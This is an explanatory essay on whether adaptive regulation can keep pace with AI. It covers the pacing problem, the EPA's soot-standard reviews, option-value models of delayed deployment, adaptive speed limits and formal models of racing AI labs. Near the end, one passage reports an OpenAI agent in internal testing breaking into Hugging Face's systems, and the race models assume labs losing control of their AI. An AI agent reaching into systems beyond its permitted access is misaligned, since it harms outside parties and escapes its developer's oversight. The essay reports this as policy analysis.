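# Governing powerful technologies under competitive pressure: can adaptive regulation keep pace with deployment?

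## What it means for regulation to keep pace

Governments regulate technology largely because of externalities, the harms and benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. New technologies are harder to regulate because officials have to write rules while they are still finding out what the harms are, and firms keep building and selling in the meantime. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives nanotechnology as an example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Some fifteen years earlier, he had heard people in discussions insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

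Some of the delay is sensible. Officials who regulate an invention as soon as it appears may see it fizzle out, or may find that they have regulated the wrong thing. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, calls this the "information problem." But waiting has risks too. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is that people can hardly foresee a technology's harms early on, and by the time the harms are plain, the technology is hard to change.

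In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses the dilemma to explain the record of Anthropic, the AI developer he runs. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that required developers to do little more than disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early statute might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block a model. Amodei has a commercial interest in this account, since his company sells the technology being regulated. Still, the account fits the dilemma, because binding rules persuaded him only once models with dangerous hacking abilities existed.

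### Four speeds

In AI, at least four things move at different speeds: model capabilities, product releases, the spread of those products through the economy, and rulemaking.

AI capabilities have advanced very fast. By Amodei's account, frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability reached so far) went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Progress could speed up further if AI systems build more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In its full form, this happens with no human involvement. Automated AI research is one of the four dangers that Amodei wants outside testers to check for, because it could bring on the other three sooner.

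Deployment means putting a technology into real use, including inside the company that built it. Its timing depends mostly on the developer, who can go ahead without waiting for a legislature. The European Commission circulated its first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT nineteen months later, while legislators were still working on the text. Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that expert knowledge can go stale within months at this rate.

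Diffusion, the spread of a deployed technology through firms, households and public bodies, is harder to measure. If Amodei is right about code, AI has already spread through the companies that build it. For everyone else, we have to rely largely on forecasts. Reuel and Undheim cite one from 2024 that puts the yearly value of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to the US economy at about $1 trillion by 2032. A forecast that old is weak evidence about the present, but even this rather optimistic one allows a decade from ChatGPT's release for generative AI to reach that value.

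The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a little over three years after the draft, and its duties start to apply between six and thirty-six months after publication. An agency rule can take nearly as long. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider its soot limit and issued a new one in March 2024, thirty-three months later. These two cases may not be typical, though Amodei also allows Congress "several years" to act.

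A single agency rule can take three years, which is most of the time AI coding took to go from useless to routine. That delay may be tolerable for a rule on how hospitals use AI, which has to keep up with diffusion, but it looks far too long for a rule on which capabilities a frontier model may have, which has to keep up with their growth.

### Rules made for revision

Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence about a technology's benefits and harms comes in. Broad wording can help a law cover new cases of a familiar kind, but the law still needs revision when its categories stop making sense. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) illustrates this with the AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose and assumed that each system had one. The models behind products like ChatGPT could help with a diagnosis, write a story or produce software, so they belonged in several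 risk classes at once, and no generous reading of the draft could fix that. The European Parliament added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which it could do only because the Act was not yet law.

*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference in London, describes several tools for revising rules. The simplest is scheduled review, which sets a date for re-examining a rule but leaves it in force if the review is missed. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025, with a mid-term review due in 2017. By 2016 oil was much cheaper than officials had assumed, which put the programme's original cost–benefit case in doubt before the review had begun. A sunset clause goes further and ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, as with US tax breaks for wind and solar plants.

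Other rules apply only above a threshold, and an agency that can change the threshold can update the rule without new legislation. The AI Act, which has its own update clauses, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim worry that better algorithms will deliver the same abilities with less computing, and that developers will split a model into several products that each stay close to the threshold. Changing the threshold helps with the first problem, but it is less clear that it helps with the second.

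An agency also needs evidence to guide its revisions. Some of this comes from incident reporting, which requires firms to tell the regulator when something goes wrong. Accident investigation in aviation is a more thorough version. Regulatory sandboxes provide evidence earlier by letting firms try out a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency can approve a drug first for the patients who need it most and widen the approval as data arrive. Hans-Georg Eichler of that agency warned the IRGC conference that if the promised studies never come, withdrawing the product is difficult or impossible.

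Technical standards specify in detail how to build or test something, and specialists can in principle revise them faster than legislators can revise a statute. In practice, a standard can remain in force after the reason for it is gone. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the conference the example of cast metal parts. Regulators once required extra metal in them because nobody could be sure how sound a casting was. Engineers now understand casting well, but the extra metal is still required.

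Soft law, the loosest of these instruments, consists of codes, standards and pledges that set expectations but are not directly enforceable in court. Marchant favours it for AI because people can write it quickly, drop it if it fails, and apply it across borders. It can still be enforced indirectly. Top journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed the agreed standards, and insurers can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a guideline. But when Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Soft law is also weakest where competition is fiercest. Marchant concedes that guidelines work better where firms gain by following them, and that some AI guidelines would cut into profits.

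### Planned adaptation in the United States

Every American president since the 1970s has asked agencies to re-examine their old rules, but progress has been slow, according to Bennear and Wiener (2021) in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had succeeded. They used the term "planned adaptation" for a programme that both produces new evidence about a rule and is obliged to revise the rule in response. To qualify, a programme needed a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-evaluation.

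The search began with records of a 1992 initiative by President George H. W. Bush, who gave agencies ninety days to review all their rules. A later summary of the results covered nearly forty agencies and yielded eleven candidates. Administrative lawyers and officials suggested twelve more when asked, and nine government-wide measures brought the total to 32.

More than half of the initiatives failed the first check, that they had happened and had dealt with the substance of the rules. Six were announcements of reviews every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out. Some of the rest had changed rules without gathering evidence, while others had gathered evidence but not changed rules. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies on what its past rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency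 had used one to adjust a rule.

Five programmes qualified: air pollution standards, aviation safety, drug safety after approval, and two sets of nutrition guidelines, one for people and one for animals. That count may be too high. McCray and colleagues call the drug programme a weak form, since it relied on busy doctors to suspect a medicine they had prescribed and report it. The nutrition reviews had lost their steady funding and went ahead only when someone could assemble sponsors. The count may also be too low, because the search was informal and mostly confined to federal health, safety and environmental rules. McCray and colleagues expect that a closer look might find more cases.

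The explanations for why agencies so seldom review their existing rules are conjectures, not findings. Agencies may worry that a rule is hard to enforce if everyone expects it to change, that revising it will look like flip-flopping, and that they can't afford to reopen old rules when the budget barely covers new ones. It is more puzzling that outside groups don't push for review either, since they spend heavily on fighting new rules. Firms may prefer a bad rule to a changing one because they can plan around it. Public-interest groups may fear losing to richer opponents if every rule were repeatedly reopened.

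Where planned adaptation existed, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it. In all five cases, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from the people who decided on the rule. A scheduled review also encourages research in the meantime, because nobody has much reason to pay for studies of a decision that everyone treats as permanent.

The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. Under section 7409 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, the head of the EPA must complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years, starting in 1980, and revise them as appropriate, but may also do so sooner. An independent committee of seven, including a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, reviews the same material and tells the agency what research is missing. Its advice is due about a year before the agency's decision, according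 to the federal appeals court in Washington in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The EPA must give reasons if it departs from that advice in any important respect. The EPA's head appoints the members, so their independence has limits, though Congressional Research Service (2007) found that the committee had sharply criticised several of the agency's decisions.

Regulators learned a good deal about soot, which they call particulate matter. The first standard covered all suspended particles, in effect visible smoke. Studies then tied the worst health effects to smaller particles, and the EPA moved its limit to those under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. By one calculation that McCray and colleagues cite, soot control accounted for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of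 *all* US regulation, with very wide uncertainty.

The EPA has a poor record of reviewing its standards on time. Several reviews began only after lawsuits, and *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner*, in the Environmental Law Reporter, shows a court rejecting the EPA's proposed timetable and setting its own. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the programme, reports that the reviews for ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide were all overdue by April 2026. The EPA had last completed a carbon monoxide review in 2011. Nobody was suing this time, because environmental groups expected to dislike the conclusions of the current administration's reviews and preferred the old standards. The court in the Kentucky case called the five-year duty an "action-forcing device", but it depends on someone wanting a review enough to sue for one.

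In 2020 the EPA kept the soot limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, with its science advisers divided. Under a new president it reconsidered, the advisers agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and in 2024 the agency set the limit at 9. After the next change of president, the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. In June 2026 the court refused, and held that the agency may revise a standard early without a full review. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, interprets the ruling as keeping quick revisions available when new science appears. Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* reports that the EPA missed its February 2026 deadline for naming the areas that breach the limit, and that a court gave it a new deadline in 2027.

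### Preventing harm, coping with it, and the price of flexible rules

Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, list four features that often set emerging technologies apart from older risks such as soot, which regulators have had decades to study. Information is scarce at first, the technology keeps changing, outcomes may be extremely good or bad, and people may react to the regulation itself by getting around it or turning against it.

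For the first two features, they recommend adaptive regulation as the default. For the extreme outcomes, they recommend specifying the outcomes and planning with scenarios. This seems right, since a regulator can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. For the reactions, they argue that regulators should combine preventing harm with coping with it. They call coping "adaptation", which is different from adaptive regulation. Amodei's proposals include both. A power to block dangerous models would prevent harm, and wage insurance would help people who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI, even if prevention fails or developers find a way round the rule.

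Adaptive rules also have drawbacks. A firm that expects the rules to change may put off investing, and Kenneth Oye of MIT told the IRGC conference that firms also suspect revisions will only ever make rules stricter. Each review is another chance to lobby, and Reuel and Undheim list regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, as one risk of the approach. Schrepel worries that if officials can reshape a rule at will, people can no longer rely on the law, and enforcement may become arbitrary.

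Planned revision seems to reduce political swings in regulation without removing them. Its supporters usually argue that technology, not review, causes the instability. A fixed rule becomes outdated until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul, which is worse for investors than a change whose date they knew, so supporters recommend planning revisions and announcing the procedure in advance. This argument is only partly persuasive. Nobody could have predicted the soot limit between 2020 and 2026 from the statutory calendar, and the result of the presidential election was a better guide. But the procedure did keep the EPA from easily abandoning the 2024 limit, and an agency that wants to rescind the rule through a new rulemaking has to give reasons that will stand up in court.

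### Races between developers and races between states

A regulator has to account for the reactions of competitors, among others. A race is a contest that rewards arriving before a rival, so each side gains by moving faster. AI has two kinds of race, and people who argue about regulation often switch between them.

Developers compete for customers, investment and staff. Reuel and Undheim describe how ChatGPT's success led the technology industry to put far more resources into generative AI than into earlier kinds of AI. A developer that holds back on its own may fall behind. But a government can impose a common rule, a restriction that binds all competing developers in its country at once, so that no firm falls behind the others by complying.

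States compete for military and economic advantage, and no authority above them can bind them all. National laws stop at the border, so a common rule for states needs an agreement, and each side has to believe that the other is keeping to it. When someone objects that slowing down would only let a rival win, the answer therefore depends on where the rival is. A legislature can answer the objection by binding both companies if they are in the same country, but it cannot do that alone if the rival is abroad. In that case, critics may see a rule that settles the race between domestic developers as a handicap in the race between states.

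## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are not yet known

Even a society with no rivals has to decide how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Suppose one planner controls the whole process and cares about everyone it affects. Going slowly makes people wait longer for the benefits, but if she goes fast, she may discover the harm only when she can no longer undo the deployment. The right pace depends on whether deployment can be undone and on how she finds out about the harm.

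Economists distinguish learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives over time even if nobody scales the technology up, from learning by doing, in which evidence comes from use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case of learning by doing. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late for an early warning. Waiting longer to launch the tool would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the internal tests contained it too.

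### A worked example

Suppose a technology can run for two periods and has a 90% chance of being safe. Full deployment yields a benefit of 1 per period if the technology is safe and a loss of 6 per period if it is not. Nobody can undo a deployment. For simplicity, a benefit in the second period counts as much as one in the first.

Deploying at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 per period, or 0.6 in total, which is better than never deploying. But suppose the planner will learn after one period whether the technology is harmful, even if no one uses it. She can then wait and deploy only if the news is good, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting loses 0.3 in the first period but gains 0.6 in the second, because she no longer runs a 10% risk of being stuck with a loss of 6. The net gain of 0.3 is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

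If we can learn whether the technology is safe only by using it, waiting just postpones the same gamble and is worth 0.3. A pilot at a tenth of full scale is worth 0.87. It yields 0.03 in the first period, and a safe technology then goes to full scale, which adds 0.9. An unsafe one stays at a tenth, because nobody can undo the pilot either, and that subtracts 0.06.

| Choice | Value if time alone reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
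|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait one period | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Run a 10% pilot | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The pilot is nearly as good as the best choice in one column and is the best choice in the other, so it is attractive to a planner who doesn't know how she will learn. But the example assumes that a small pilot reveals as much as full deployment. That assumption would fail if a harm were rare or appeared only when everyone used the technology at once.

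Restraint is better here because deployment is irreversible. If the planner could withdraw an unsafe technology after the first period, deploying at once would be worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, more than any other choice. Waiting becomes better than deploying at once when the chance that withdrawal fails exceeds one half. If the chance of harm is below about one in thirteen, the planner should deploy at once even though she can't withdraw the technology later.

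Suppose the planner is replaced by a firm that collects all the benefit but bears only a third of the harm. The firm values immediate deployment at 1.4 and waiting at 0.9, so it deploys at once. It has the same evidence and beliefs as the planner and isn't reckless by its own standards, but most of the harm is an externality. A charge equal to the harm the firm ignores, 0.8 in expectation, would cut the value of immediate deployment to 0.6, and the firm would wait.

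### Learning by waiting, over decades

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster", and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they proved to damage learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows in proportion to the technology's quality, since a more capable tool does more damage when people misuse it.

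Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) until one strikes. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × the chance of getting stuck with that technology × the value it would lose by being stuck. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

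In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster, an average of twenty years before it strikes, and even odds that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about forty years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch until about year eighteen, when the probability of disaster has fallen to around 9%, and that most adoption should happen in the second half of the forty years.

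The paper's most surprising result is that full adoption should take almost sixty years when the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters comparatively little. Under the formula, the first sectors can switch sooner, after about nine years, but the most dangerous ones have to wait much longer.

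These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a timetable for AI. The economists chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. If damage is small relative to output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

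A bigger limitation is that, in the model, society learns only by waiting. A disaster is as likely to come to light when no sector has adopted the technology as when every sector has. The economists defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. If harms came to light only through use, society would learn nothing from eighteen years in which nobody used the technology.

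Firms in the model ignore part of the harm, so they adopt too early, as in the two-period example. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the sector that ought to wait longest might switch first. A single tax on the technology slows every sector but can't change the order. Separate taxes for each sector can change it, but they require detailed knowledge of the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", by which they mean letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring the rest until a set date, rather than running a supervised trial.

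### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator usually knows less than the firm about the technology and about how much risk the firm wants to take. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what rule such a regulator should choose when people can learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it.

In their model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, through deployment or development, and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the benefit or harm grows with scale. The two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect might appear only after a technology has run at scale for long enough. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it either escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the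 gains.

The regulator can tax, subsidize or forbid any path the firm might take. Since she doesn't know what the firm knows or wants, she looks for the rule whose worst-case value to society is highest.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. A speed limit caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in a given time, rather than its final level. American aviation regulators imposed one when they capped monthly production of the Boeing 737 MAX. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sets the cap at each date to the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using her own evidence. The firm can scale up to the cap free of charge but may not exceed it.

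*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the two economists, proposed something similar, a cap on scale that moves as the regulator learns. Its model included only learning by doing. When evidence also arrives over time, a scale that is too risky this year may be acceptable next year, even if nobody has scaled up in between.

In the two-period example, the first-period cap would be zero if time alone reveals the truth, and a tenth of full scale if only use reveals it (assuming no smaller pilot would be enough). In the second period, good news would raise the cap to full scale, while bad news would leave it unchanged.

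The first theorem is that no rule offers a better guarantee than the speed limit. The regulator can't count on the firm knowing anything she doesn't, so she can't guarantee a better result than she would get by running the technology herself. The speed limit guarantees that result because a firm under the cap can depart from her preferred path only by going slower, and when a firm that likes risk more than society does still chooses to hold back, society benefits too. Proving that last step takes up much of the paper's appendix, because the firm may be holding back today only to keep its options open tomorrow.

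The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her rule. Other rules can match the guarantee by combining the same cap with a payment to firms that scale up towards it. But the payment could lead a firm to scale up to the cap despite bad news that only it has, so the regulator would later want to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that, when a technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee against both unknowns.

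This is useful because regulators can rarely commit themselves to future policy. But the theorem assumes a single regulator whose aims stay the same, and a speed limit would be as vulnerable to a change of president as the American soot limit.

The results depend on several other assumptions. The firm has to be more willing to take risks than society is. If it is more cautious, perhaps because it would take the blame for any accident and see little of the benefit, a cap won't make it adopt the technology faster. The regulator has to be able to observe the scale of the technology and stop anyone who exceeds the cap. The technology also has to be good or bad as a whole, which doesn't fit a tool that both helps hospitals and corrupts elections well.

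The guarantee also depends on the quality of the regulator's evidence. A regulator who learns little will hold back safe technologies along with dangerous ones, so incident reports and independent tests are very valuable under this rule.

Slowing down can also give engineers time to fix a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good while people work on it, as long as the repair is no easier at larger scale. In the two-period example, if waiting one period gave engineers an even chance of repairing an unsafe technology, waiting would be worth 0.95 instead of 0.9.

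None of this settles whether AI needs a speed limit now. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Writing in June 2026, they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling.

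### The case for delaying regulation instead

Will Rinehart and Adam Thierer, who have both written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accept that flexibility is valuable but apply the point to regulation. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the concept of a real option from finance, where a firm that can make an investment but is not obliged to may gain by waiting until it knows more. By waiting, a regulator can likewise see where the problems are before writing a statute. Rinehart argues that consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law already apply to AI in the meantime.

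This argument is stronger if rules are hard to undo, and Thierer thinks they are. His *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. He prefers soft law, backed by lawsuits and recalls when something goes wrong. In a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog, he wrote that innovation advocates may see the pacing problem as more of a "pacing benefit", since it stops outdated rules from holding back useful inventions. He added that some new technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

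The two-period example shows when this argument works. If the regulator waits, the firm deploys at once. When she can order a withdrawal after the first period, waiting is worth 1.2 to society, and Rinehart is right that she should watch and learn. When deployment is irreversible, waiting is worth only 0.6, because by the time she has learned enough to act, she can no longer undo the deployment.

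But Thierer's point about old rules still applies in that case. If the regulator imposes a one-period ban, inertia may keep it in force after the technology has proved safe. If the chance of that is greater than one in three, the ban is worth less than immediate deployment. The Deloitte figures don't measure this chance, since many rules that nobody has updated may still be good. They do suggest that any temporary restriction should have a sunset clause.

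Thierer makes an exception for catastrophic harm. He thinks precaution is most justified when harms are, among other things, irreversible or catastrophic, and that existential risks need attention sooner than other concerns. Given that exception, Thierer and the economists disagree less about principle than about which technologies qualify. Rinehart would handle speculative risks at the federal level, and says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention." That seems wrong for an irreversible harm unless detection comes early enough to prevent it.

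Harm that arises before public release is also a problem for the wait-and-see view. Recalls and consumer protection mostly deal with products already on sale, and a regulator who waits for problems to appear in the market won't see what happens inside a developer's own systems. Liability can still deter a developer from running dangerous tests, but only if victims can trace the damage to the developer and the developer can pay for it.

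### The case that diffusion is already slow

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for doubting that AI needs new measures to slow it down. They argue that practical obstacles already slow its spread. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both of these from adoption and diffusion. Even if methods improve very quickly, people still have to turn them into reliable products and reorganise their work around those products. Factories saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.

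Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers had to learn through road testing, and an informal limit kept each round only somewhat larger than the one before. In general use, 40% of American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old and don't show how fast adoption has been since.

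Electricity took about forty years to be adopted, which is roughly the pace Acemoglu and Lensman recommend in their slower case. But their planner delays adoption in the sectors that could do the most damage to society, which ordinary friction doesn't reliably do. A hospital has good reason to be careful with a tool that misses sepsis, because it is responsible for its patients, while a platform that profits from disinformation has much less reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate new dangers as they appear. They point to the trading curbs that followed the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a plunge in share prices. Markets recovered from that crash, so regulators had time to learn from it.

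A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that slow diffusion doesn't protect against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can do harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption." For misuse, the essay relies on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. People made the internet safer by fixing software and paying for bug reports, without restricting access to computers. To guard against biological attacks, the essay recommends better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

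Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on releasing models because they expect openly available models to catch up within months, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep dangerous abilities scarce. They accept that well-run tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months might be valuable if defenders used them, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say governments have so far invested too little in resilience. Defences against a harm that society can't recover from have to be in place beforehand, which is a reason to want the extra time.

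Their argument also assumes that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, so that the speed of progress in methods matters little. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers build a superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab. Society gets a long warning if useful progress needs constant contact with customers, but loses most of that warning if AI systems can improve their successors inside the lab.

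An incident in July 2026 showed that harm can reach outsiders before any release. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI-linked Hugging Face breach raises AI risk fears*, reports that an OpenAI agent in internal testing got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Both companies said they had contained it, so it was not an irreversible disaster, and a single case can't show that most harm will arise this way. But slow adoption by customers did not prevent it, and a cap on public releases would not have covered it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could have covered it, because it applies to development as well as deployment, but the regulator would have needed to know what OpenAI was running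 internally.

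## What a race does to safety: models of competing developers

The firm in the two-period example had no competitors, but it still deployed too early because it did not bear all of the harm. A rival adds a second reason to hurry, and researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out how strong that reason is and what would weaken it. Nobody has observed such a race from start to finish, so the researchers have had to assume most of the numbers in their models.

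### Speed bought with safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed an early and very simple model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is then the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and less to the losers, depending on how much they mind losing, which is called enmity.

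Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win. The extra risk matters only if that team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. With more teams, the extra risk matters to each one less often, while the advantage from cutting safety stays the same. The teams stop cutting safety when it equals μ/(en), where e is enmity and μ is how widely capability varies between teams. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so cutting safety gains little.

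The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's or their own capability. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety if the runner-up is close behind, and with more teams the runner-up is usually closer. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

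The result about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on the strong assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes this assumption so that a lead only improves a team's chances. Teams that discover they are close still cut corners, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive, so *Racing to the Precipice* is a rather weak argument for secrecy.

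### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the externality and the contest together. Three identical labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

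The hazard is that a lab loses control of its AI, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches the dangerous stages, though it also spends longer at each of them. Gan calls the net saving from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. It is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the takeoff, so a V of 1% lowers that total by 0.01. (A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39.)

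The prize is commercial leadership, and arriving early makes a lab more likely to win it but does not guarantee it. A one-month lead over a rival improves a lab's odds against that rival by about 8%. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, up from a third if all three were level. The prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, so it is half the value of the whole industry.

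Suppose a common rule delays all three labs by a month. The hazard falls by V. Each lab receives its payoff a month later, which lowers the payoff's present value by the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25%. Each lab's odds of winning stay the same because all three slow equally. The labs as a group should accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

A lab that slows down alone gains only V/3, because only its own third of the industry's hazard falls. Waiting a month costs it the same 0.25%, but also lowers its chance of beating its rivals by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected earnings. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

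For N labs, the condition is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5) and κ measures how strongly arrival dates affect the odds (0.075 per month). With three labs, the threshold is 8.25%, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality, and 7.5% for the contest. Only the discounting term would apply under a common rule, so a racing lab requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay. It would reject a month's delay that, if all three labs took it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%.

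### Faster races, more labs and lone restraint

Gan's main results follow from how far labs slow down before V drops to the level they demand.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
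| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

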